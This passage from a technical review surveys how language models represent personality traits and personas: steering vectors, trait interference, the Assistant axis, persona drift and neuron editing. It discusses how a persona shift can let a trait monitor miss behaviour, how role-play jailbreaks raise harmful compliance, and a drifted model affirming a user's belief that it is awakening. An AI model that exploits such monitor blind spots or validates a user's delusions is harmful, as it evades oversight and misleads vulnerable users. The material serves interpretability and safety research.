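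It is also unclear how many directions have little or no effect on a real model's output. The Jacobian has about 50,000 rows (one per token) and between 2,000 and 8,000 columns, so its shape doesn't force it to have a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice its effective rank, the number of directions that appreciably affect the output, is much lower than the number of columns. As evidence, they report that activations on 200 prompts varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

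But this measures which directions activations vary along, while the argument depends on which directions affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two coincide. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts cannot reveal variation along more than 199 directions, so the method would find a large "null space" in any wide network. The Jacobian also differs between texts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

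### Same trait scores, different outputs

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on behavior. They computed steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, then added a random perpendicular vector to each. Classifiers scored the responses to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores for the original and altered vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors, d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait in both models.

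Other versions of the test gave less clear results. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. On one set of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to classifier scores varying more for abstract traits, but d is divided by that variation, so more variation should make d smaller.

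Even the clean results are weak evidence about null spaces. The random control vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested barely affected trait scores on their own, so adding one to a working vector should not affect the score much either. An added vector only has to be irrelevant to the trait to produce this result. The added vectors also had length 1, which may be very short compared with the steering vector.

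Another test compared each steering vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by a d of only 0.19. This looks like a real instance of the three-coordinate example. However, d would also be small if neither vector had changed the sentiment much, and Frising and Balcells found that directions of maximum variance did not work for steering.

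The logits give a more direct test, because a vector in the null space should leave them almost unchanged. For this test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector and measured the distance between the logits before and after.

| Trait | Qwen: steering | Qwen: adding the perpendicular vector | Llama: steering | Llama: adding the perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
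| Formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 119.12 | 64.36 |
| Sentiment | 67.56 | 62.79 | 87.67 | 61.84 |
| Truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 206.04 | 121.33 |
| Politeness | 53.14 | 52.95 | 116.88 | 98.70 |
| Agreeableness | 75.66 | 64.64 | 119.98 | 85.01 |

The supposedly inert vectors are not in the null space. In Qwen, adding them moved the logits by 40.93 for formality, almost as far as steering did, and further than steering did for truthfulness. In Llama, adding them had between 54% and 84% of the effect of steering.

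Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from a different comparison. Replacing the formality vector with an unrelated random vector of the same length changed Qwen's logits by 57.78, so the perpendicular addition caused only 71% as much change. That ratio follows from simple geometry. Adding w to v moves it by the length of w. Replacing v with an unrelated vector of the same length moves it about √2 times as far, because two random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. The expected ratio is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower (0.47 to 0.68), mainly because its steering vectors moved the logits more than random vectors of the same length would.

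So the vectors are equivalent only by coarse trait scores. Adding the extra vector makes the model's next-token probabilities quite different, but a classifier still rates the text as about equally formal. A trait score therefore cannot identify a single vector, though comparing full output distributions rules out many of the vectors consistent with that score.

The best vector for reading a trait may not be the best one for producing it, because a component could carry information about the trait even if later layers ignore it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, a probe read risk calibration accurately, but steering along its direction did not have the corresponding effect. *The Steerable Self* found that adding activation vectors to small Llama models changed Big Five traits consistently in both directions, while steering along probe directions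 did not. Moskvoretskii and colleagues accordingly describe persona vectors as a summary of the representation, not a complete account of the mechanism.

### Adding trait vectors together

If traits were independent, an engineer could build a character by adding and subtracting vectors, for example outgoing plus compassionate minus nervous. Feng, Zhao and colleagues claim in *PERSONA* (2026) that this works because trait vectors are "approximately orthogonal" (nearly perpendicular). They used the persona-vector procedure to extract ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five trait. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

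Their most careful test held the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion went only from 84.2 to 86.1. Results at four neighboring layers were similar. This is good evidence that the two traits can move separately, but it covers only one pair of traits, and agreeableness started so high that it had little room to rise.

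The vectors are not all perpendicular. Vectors for opposite ends of a trait point in strongly opposing directions, as expected, but the nervous and careless vectors resemble each other. Feng and colleagues suggest that this similarity comes from writing that portrays anxious people as inattentive or clumsy. Steering with some vectors also changed how often the model responded unsafely. Without steering, it gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of a standard set of harmful prompts. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8% and the careless vector to 29.1%, while the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%.

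When two vectors overlap, adding both distorts how far the activation moves along each one. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, it moves 1 + c units along each. *ORBIT* (2026) measured cosines of 0.46 between casual and empathetic tones and −0.45 between concise and expert tones. At length 1, adding the first pair would move the activation 1.46 units along each vector instead of 1, and adding the second pair would move it only 0.55.

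A common remedy is to remove the overlap before adding. Subbiah and colleagues write this as

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · u₁) u₁

where u₁ is the first trait's vector scaled to length 1. The new vector v₂′ is exactly perpendicular to the first. The result depends on which trait comes first, since the first vector stays intact and the second gives up the shared part.

### Perpendicular vectors with overlapping effects

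Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing the overlap between trait directions makes the traits independent. They extracted Big Five directions from Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B and found substantial overlap. They then adjusted the directions in five ways. The strictest makes all five directions exactly perpendicular without favoring any trait. With each version, they steered the models toward and away from each trait, and a judge model rated the responses from 1 to 5 on all five traits.

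The table gives the difference between the two steering directions in Llama, so the largest possible change is 4 points.

| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | Change after making directions perpendicular | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
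| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Steering toward openness lowered neuroticism by more than it raised openness. Making the directions perpendicular hardly helped, and it made the text less fluent. Text steered toward openness scored about 4.4 for fluency, down from 5.0 in Bhandari and colleagues' earlier work, and text steered away from openness scored about 2.8, down from 3.8. They think the adjustment removes shared components that the model needs for fluent writing.

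The three-coordinate example shows how perpendicular vectors can have overlapping effects. The pushes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular, but both raise the first logit, and the second push also raises the second logit. The layers after the intervention determine a push's effect, and they don't necessarily preserve right angles.

Some of the interference may also come from how researchers define and measure traits. The Big Five are correlated in people, and a judge that rates a response as curious and open may also rate it as less anxious. The overlap was more extreme in the 35-billion-parameter model mentioned above, where a search for five agentic traits found one dominant axis, from asking the user to acting alone. However, the measures of all five traits came from the model's tool use, so it is unclear whether the single axis comes from the model or from the measurements.

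Bhandari and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the clean separation in *PERSONA*. In Ministral, steering extraversion changed agreeableness by 3.3 points, slightly more than it changed extraversion itself. Feng and colleagues tested the reverse direction in a different model, varying the compassionate vector and measuring extraversion. They also moved their target by only 13 points out of 100, whereas Bhandari and colleagues moved most traits across more than half of the available range. Perhaps traits separate less well under stronger steering, but neither study varied the strength in a way that would settle this.

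Steering several traits at different layers adds another problem. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that researchers usually compute each vector from unsteered activations. Once a vector at layer 10 has shifted the activations, a vector at layer 20 acts on states unlike those it was computed from, and it may no longer line up with its trait.

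### All 171 pairs of generic traits

Results from a single pair of traits can easily be misleading. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20, with α = 2.5 for each, and compared each trait's score with its best score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait still scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points.

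Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive, so simple addition worked as intended for 37% of them. The 120 pairs that combined two steerable traits included all 40 destructive pairs, along with 35 constructive and 45 dominant ones. Of the 48 pairs with one steerable trait and one natural trait, 26 were constructive and 22 dominant. All three pairs of natural traits were constructive.

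Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, but the pattern partly follows from their definitions. A natural trait scores at least 70 without any vector, so its score can stay high as long as the text remains fairly normal. A steerable trait scores highly only with its vector, so anything that disturbs the vector's effect can lower the score.

The 40 failures could also have several causes. Some traits contradict each other, as optimistic and somber do, so no response could score highly on both. In other cases, two full-strength vectors may have pushed the activations too far. Zeng and colleagues did not pair a trait vector with a random vector of equal length, which would show how often the extra push alone causes a failure. Without that control, the 171 pairs are better evidence that adding strong vectors is unreliable than that particular traits conflict inside the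 model.

### Does a combination of traits have its own direction?

Researchers who add vectors to combine traits assume that a character who is both logical and inventive is the sum of a logical one and an inventive one. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by extracting a direction for the combination itself. They used the eight "functions" of Carl Jung's typology, such as introverted thinking (checking the logic of ideas) and extraverted intuition (generating possibilities). The typology has little scientific support, and Zai and colleagues treat it only as a convenient set of dimensions.

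Researchers had three small models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire for each. The direction for a single cognitive function was the average activation of the ten highest-scoring characters minus that of the ten lowest. For a pair of functions, they added the two scores, ranked the characters by the sum and computed a new direction the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the joint direction for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition changed both scores.

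They then looked for the weighted sum of the two single directions that came closest to the joint one:

joint ≈ w₁ · first + w₂ · second

The joint direction has length 1, so the length of the leftover part, or residual, ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match. Across 12 pairs, the residual averaged 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. When the joint direction was rebuilt from unrelated functions instead, the residual averaged 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively. A residual of 0.38 means that the two single directions account for 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, of the joint direction's squared length.

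Adding the two single directions approximates the joint direction fairly well, but the quality varies by pair. In Llama, the residual was only 0.24 for introverted intuition with extraverted thinking, but 0.65 for introverted sensing with extraverted intuition. Gemma's low average residual is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because in half of its pairs the joint direction was largely a copy of one of the two single directions.

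The residual might reflect something specific to the combination of the two functions, or it might be noise. Each direction came from only 20 characters, and two estimates of the same function from different characters would also differ. Comparing such estimates would show how much of the residual is noise. Zai and colleagues also did not check whether the rebuilt direction steers as well as the joint one, which matters more to an engineer than the geometry.

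Random vectors left a residual of 1.00, whereas directions for unrelated functions left 0.77 or less, so all the directions have something in common.

### A shared direction in fine-tuned models

Trait directions share an even larger common part when researchers train the traits into a model's weights. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned on examples of a different trait. For each version, the researchers averaged the change in layer-31 activations from the original model over 50 neutral prompts. This gave one direction per trait and 276 pairs to compare.

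All 276 pairwise cosines were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. Even traits that look like opposites in behavior, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, moved the activations partly in the same direction. About 52% of each direction's length lay along one shared axis, which Hunter and colleagues call drift. Two directions that shared only this axis would have a cosine of about 0.27 (0.52 × 0.52).

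The shared axis probably reflects what any fine-tuning of this kind does to a base model (one that has only been pretrained), since all 24 training sets taught the model to answer questions. A fine-tuning direction is computed by subtracting the original model from the fine-tuned one, so it includes every general effect of training. Persona vectors largely avoid this problem because the two sets of responses they compare come from the same model.

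Hunter and colleagues grouped the traits by how they rose and fell together in the models' behavior, and some pairs sat at opposite ends of a group. Even with the shared axis removed, the directions for these pairs pointed apart no more than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). Only one of the six behavioral groupings, empathy, also appeared as an axis in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. So traits can be related in behavior without their directions being related in the same way, at least when the directions are computed from averages at one layer on neutral prompts.

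Later experiments on chat models also showed drift in behavior. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on one trait at a time and scored it on 24 traits. Whichever trait they targeted, the model tended to show less care for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient. Across the 24 traits, its average change correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model, so fine-tuning seems to have partly undone the character it gained in post-training.

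These side effects also suggest that overlap between trait directions is not the main cause of how traits interact. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if overlap were the main cause, training on trait A should change trait B about as much as training on B changes A. But training on spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43 standardized units, while training on power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Across three models, the correlation between each effect and its reverse was only 0.18. It was 0.56 when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for showing a trait. Both the training method and the examples evidently matter, and Hunter and colleagues note that examples written to show one trait always carry hints of others.

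### The same trait in a different persona

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model in its default Assistant persona, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, treat as one of many personas a model can represent. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, reports that the vectors changed materially when researchers prompted models to adopt various personas and extracted the vectors again under each one. A model encodes assertiveness, for example, differently depending on the persona it has adopted. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and vectors that differed more in direction also differed in how they steered the model and how well they worked as probes.

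A monitor could miss a trait if the trait's direction changes with the persona. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when activations project more than 3 units onto the assertiveness vector v, and an assertive reply from the default Assistant moves them 4 units along v. Under another persona, assertiveness might lie along a vector v′ whose cosine with v is 0.5. An equally assertive reply would then move activations 4 units along v′ but only 4 × 0.5 = 2 units along v, too few to raise the alarm. Steering would also be less effective, because adding 4 units along v would move the activation only 2 units along v′ and √(16 − 4), or about 3.5, units perpendicular to it, which would change something else.

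A persona can also shift every activation by a constant amount, whether or not the reply is assertive. If that shift adds 2 units along v, a mild reply that would otherwise score 1.5 would score 3.5 and set off a false alarm. A monitor could correct for this shift by first measuring the persona's average activation, but a change in direction would require a new vector.

The paper warns that probes and steering vectors may work worse the further a model moves from its default persona, which is when monitoring matters most. For instance, a user who talks a model into playing a manipulative character also moves it away from the conditions in which researchers calibrated the probe. A change in the trait direction might also help explain why Frising and Balcells could not steer a model whose prompt described an extraverted character, although they attribute this to natural-language instructions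 overriding the vector. Re-extracting the extraversion vector under that prompt and steering with it would help distinguish the two explanations.

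## The space of personas and the Assistant axis

If a trait's direction depends on the persona a model has adopted, the persona itself may have a location in the activations. Lu and colleagues looked for such locations by having models play hundreds of characters and comparing the average activations for each character. Each location is a point in the residual stream at one layer, usually the middle one, not a set of heads or neurons.

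### Mapping hundreds of roles

Lu and colleagues studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each. Under each prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. The models also answered 1,200 times as themselves, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

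A judge model sorted the responses by whether the tested model fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of the fully and partly role-played responses separately, so one role could produce two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

To find structure in these vectors, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. PCA subtracts the average point, then takes the direction with the largest variance as the first component. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. Suppose four roles have the coordinates reviewer (3, 1), tutor (3, −1), ghost (−3, 1) and bard (−3, −1). The average is (0, 0). The squared first coordinates add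 up to 36 and the squared second coordinates to 4, so the first component lies along the first coordinate and explains 36/40, or 90%, of the variance.

Four components explained 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, although the role vectors have thousands of dimensions. In all three models, the first component had characters like bards, ghosts and wanderers at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role's vector lines up with this component, which is called the role's loading. The loadings correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

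The other components were less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager (correlation 0.89). In Gemma, it ran from informal roles, such as bartender, to systematic ones, such as theorist. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range on the first component, but at least 27% of the way in from either edge on each of the next nine.

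### How much of the activity is personality

Depending on the model, the persona components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. These percentages describe only how activations vary at one layer, so the share of the network's weights, heads or neurons involved in personality could be much larger or smaller.

The figure is also an imperfect measure of persona in the activations. Role vectors differ in subject matter as well as character, since a pirate talks about ships. Two answers from the same Assistant on different topics can therefore also differ along these components, which would make the figure too high. Variance also leaves out traits that stay constant. If the Assistant is equally polite in every reply, its politeness shifts the average activation but adds nothing to the variance, which would make the figure too low. The safest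 conclusion is that at least two thirds of the variation in ordinary chat lies outside the directions that separate these roles. Lu and colleagues think it probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

### Does the role list decide the main axis?

PCA can only find variation that the list of roles contains. A model trained as an assistant helped write this list, and that model may already tend to vary roles from office jobs to fantasy figures.

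Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, asked the same 240 questions of 75 roles on five levels, from individuals, such as a worried parent, to institutions and nations. In the example above, this is like replacing the four roles with ones at (1, 3), (−1, 3), (1, −3) and (−1, −3), which makes the second coordinate the first component. The new roles also changed the first component in Qwen 3 32B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues had used. It now ran from small-scale to large-scale roles and explained 46% of the variance. The default Assistant was closest to the middle level.

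The new axis was also largely separate from the Assistant direction, with cosine similarities of 0.23 and 0.35 in two 8-billion-parameter models. So resemblance to the Assistant is the main difference among personas only for some lists of roles. Even with the original 275 roles, the Assistant was not at one end of the first component in Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the Llama model in the main study.

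The wording of the responses may also influence the role vectors, because they average over all the text a model writes in each role, and a ghost writes differently from a consultant. To control for this, Qin and colleagues had the models process identical text under different role prompts. The roles stayed in nearly the same order from small to large, so the axis reflects more than word choice. However, in a related test that also varied emotion and formality, scale explained 94% of the otherwise unexplained variation at the end of Qwen3-8B's role prompt but only 4% during the identical text. The same controls would show how much of the Assistant's position comes from its businesslike prose.

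### The axis as a difference of means

Because the first component can change meaning, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis directly:

a = mean(default responses) − mean(role vectors)

The second mean includes only the vectors for fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models, so at least half of the axis's squared length lies along that component. Traits such as transparent and grounded align with the Assistant end, while traits such as enigmatic and dramatic align with the opposite end.

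This definition depends on the list of roles because it uses their average, but the exact selection matters little. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the axis in Qwen 3 32B from a random set of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

The language matters much more. When Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts into 30 other languages, cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random error explains little of the Swahili difference. Two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. Correcting for this error by dividing by √(0.969 × 0.886), or about 0.93, raises the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. Translation errors could also contribute, since a model translated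 the prompts and no person checked them. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one.

These large differences in direction had little effect on steering. Yoo and colleagues tested a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave harmful help 51.1% of the time. Steering it away from the Assistant along each language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The axes are apparently similar enough for the English vector to work in other languages, even though no single vector is the Assistant direction for the whole model.

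As with persona vectors, the subtraction cancels whatever the Assistant and the roles share. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for shared features in Gemma 3 4B. The model responded to emotional messages as itself or as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and it also wrote stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. With one exception, features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of stories. The dog persona therefore seems to be the Assistant with something added, while a character in a story seems much further from the Assistant. Four personas are a small sample, but the result suggests that role-play and the Assistant are less opposed than the two ends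 of an axis imply.

### Steering toward and away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, which models often play while still describing themselves as AI. They then steered the models away from the Assistant and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Qwen's answers tended to describe an invented human life, such as that of an economist from São Paulo. Gemma's more often described nonhuman identities, and Llama's were evenly split between the two. Stronger steering often led to mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role, as when Qwen, playing a debugger, described praying to "the god of the code".

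Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses to 1,100 prompts that cast the model as a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. When steering prevented a harmful response, the model usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. Steering away from the Assistant slightly increased the rate of harmful responses.

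Steering along the axis can change the model's character, much as steering with persona vectors can change its traits. None of these experiments removed the direction, so whether the Assistant depends on it is still untested.

### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model of Gemma 2 27B, having it process the responses that the post-trained model had written. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the post-trained model's, and the Assistant again fell at one end of the first component.

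This evidence of inheritance is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because both models processed the same text. The comparison shows that the base model already distinguishes a consultant's writing from a bard's, but the base model would not necessarily take on those characters itself.

The researchers tested this more directly by using the axis from post-trained models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious ones. When the models described their own traits, they more often mentioned being friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's descriptions became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open.

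A direction taken from the finished assistant is therefore meaningful even in a network not trained to be an assistant. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, suggests that the character may inherit properties from these human archetypes. This is consistent with trait directions appearing early in OLMo-3's pretraining. Lu and colleagues think that post-training later adds other associations, including being an AI.

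### Drift during conversations

The same axis can show how Assistant-like a model is during an ordinary conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns and projected the average activation of each reply onto the axis.

Coding conversations kept the models near the Assistant end. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma moved away when users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved toward the role-playing end even though no one had asked them to play a character, which is called persona drift. In one case, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up. Qwen hedged at first. Later, after the user mentioned a worried family,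 it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the model's position from the user's latest message. They fitted a regression on embeddings (vectors that summarize meaning) of about 15,000 messages. The message predicted the position of the next reply well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect, but it barely predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

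The two numbers don't quite establish this. Suppose every reply in a coding conversation has a projection of 10 and every reply in a therapy conversation has a projection of 2. You could tell from any message which kind of conversation it belongs to, so the message would predict the projection perfectly, but it couldn't explain any change between replies because the change is always zero. Real conversations do drift, but some of the high R² probably comes from stable differences between topics. A better test would include the previous reply's projection in the regression alongside the message.

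An experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe as preliminary also gives direct evidence that part of the persona reaches each new reply through attention to earlier ones. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to describe itself as conscious and left the text unchanged, but shifted the keys and values stored for the model's own earlier tokens by about 15% along the Assistant axis. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one called itself a language model every time.

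In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin held Qwen's replies near the Assistant end but did not intervene while it processed the user's messages. The projections during those messages followed almost the same path as in the unmodified conversation. They suggest that the axis represents the user at those points. If so, a monitor that averages over the whole conversation would mix the user's character with the model's.

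### A loosely held region

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model toward one region of persona space but only loosely tethers it there. A tether implies a default position and something that keeps the model there or pulls it back. The default position is well supported, at least for these models and roles, but the evidence for a pull is weaker.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that the Assistant lies in a basin, a region where a model tends to end up and which it resists leaving. They point out that the persona that described itself as conscious appeared only after sustained pressure from the user. However, a model with no resistance, whose position just followed each request, would also stay near the Assistant while coding and leave it while discussing consciousness.

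It is also unclear why a model returns to the Assistant persona after drifting away. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen act as a broker of inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back to the Assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. It may have returned because the default region attracts it, or because explaining things is what the Assistant does. Researchers could test this by sending identical neutral messages after a philosophical conversation and after a coding one. If only the latest message matters, the model's position should be the same in both conversations from the first neutral message.

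Drift may also have more than one mechanism. Danilov and colleagues found features that are active when a model speaks as a character instead of describing one from outside. One of these features was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's samples overall, but in 23% of those in which the user expressed stress. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns, and only the second pattern looks like gradual drift.

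The finding that coding keeps models from drifting may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behavior at 12 points in a coding session with 9,643 agent steps and found substantial drift in some models, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Across 23 frontier models from 10 organizations, drift was not confined to one developer's models. The paper measured only behavior, so it doesn't show whether the models moved along an Assistant axis. But it covers current commercial systems, while Lu and colleagues studied three open models without reasoning training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the possibility that such instability arises because post-training leaves the Assistant underspecified and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

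### Angels, demons and curved spaces

Different characters can be about equally far from the Assistant, so distance alone isn't enough to tell which character a model has adopted. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then made a harmful request in the second. Across 2,750 opening turns, the distance from the Assistant after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. Harmful responses rarely followed replies near the Assistant end, but at the other end the rate depended on the role. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often.

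This is a serious limit on the axis as a measure of safety, though not on persona space as a whole, since other components could separate angels from demons. A deeper objection is that PCA and differences of means always produce straight directions, so they would return an axis even if personas lay along a curve. Lu and colleagues say their assumption of a linear Assistant is probably flawed.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, looked for curvature in the space of personas, using about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated that the personas vary along 15 to 23 dimensions. They compared the straight-line distance between two personas with the length of the shortest path through neighboring personas. To test the two measures, they took one persona and asked which of two others behaved more like it on 150 questions about situations and choices.

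Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and path distance 68.2%, with similar gains in the other models. Rescaling the directions without allowing curvature reached 64.3%, so curvature explains only part of the improvement. Path distance was still wrong in almost a third of cases, even though the comparisons were easy. In each one, one candidate was among the 5% most similar in behavior and the other among the 20% least similar. In these models, a persona's location is a fairly weak guide to how it behaves. But Xu and colleagues recorded activations only at the last token of each response, and averaging over the whole response might give a better map.

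## Neurons and weight subnetworks

Researchers have also looked for traits in a network's smallest components, its MLP neurons and individual weights. Because of superposition, a single neuron is unlikely to carry a whole trait, so they look for sets of neurons or weights. In one search they selected about 1,400 neurons, and in another, 40% of a model's weights. Researchers can use either set to change a model's personality scores, but that alone doesn't show that the trait is located there.

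### Selecting neurons by how often they fire

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, introduced a method known as NPTI. They used ChatGPT to write 180,000 questions about everyday situations, roughly 36,000 for each Big Five trait. Llama-3-8B answered them while playing characters high or low in the trait. For each neuron, the researchers calculated the share of generated tokens on which it fired (had a positive value):

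p = (tokens on which the neuron fires) / (all generated tokens)

δ = p(high trait) − p(low trait)

A neuron with δ above 0.10 counts as a high-trait neuron, and one with δ below −0.10 as a low-trait neuron. NPTI does not use the rest.

To make the model more agreeable, NPTI raises the value n of every high-trait neuron and stops every low-trait neuron from firing:

high-trait neurons: n ← n + γ · a₉₅ · f(δ)

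low-trait neurons: n ← min(0, n)

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the change, and a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual values, which keeps the change in proportion to the neuron's normal range. The function f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15))) gives more weight to neurons with a larger difference. The two groups swap roles when the goal is to make the model less agreeable.

The neurons that NPTI selected for agreeableness include neuron 12,975 in layer 15. Its value was mostly above zero when the model played an agreeable character and mostly below zero when it played a disagreeable one. Suppose it fired on 62% of tokens for the agreeable character and 38% for the disagreeable one. Then δ is 0.24, well above the threshold, and f(δ) is about 0.71. If a₉₅ is 0.5, the usual setting of γ = 1.4 adds 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.5, to the neuron's value. A neuron that fired on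 50% and 42% of tokens would have a δ of 0.08, so NPTI would not change it.

The edits have a strong effect. Five people ranked five methods' responses to 200 questions. NPTI had an average rank of 2.27, slightly better than a detailed personality prompt (2.32) and fine-tuning (2.37).

### Selecting neurons by the size of the difference

Firing frequency doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds. *DPN-LE* uses the neuron's actual value, recorded at the last token of 1,000 high-trait and 1,000 low-trait prompts. It calculates two numbers:

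s = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

d = s / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the neuron's values on the two sets of prompts, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. The second number is Cohen's d. The method selects a neuron only if |d| is above 0.8 and |s| is in the top 0.5% for its layer. It then adds γs to the neuron's value to strengthen the trait, or subtracts γs to weaken it.

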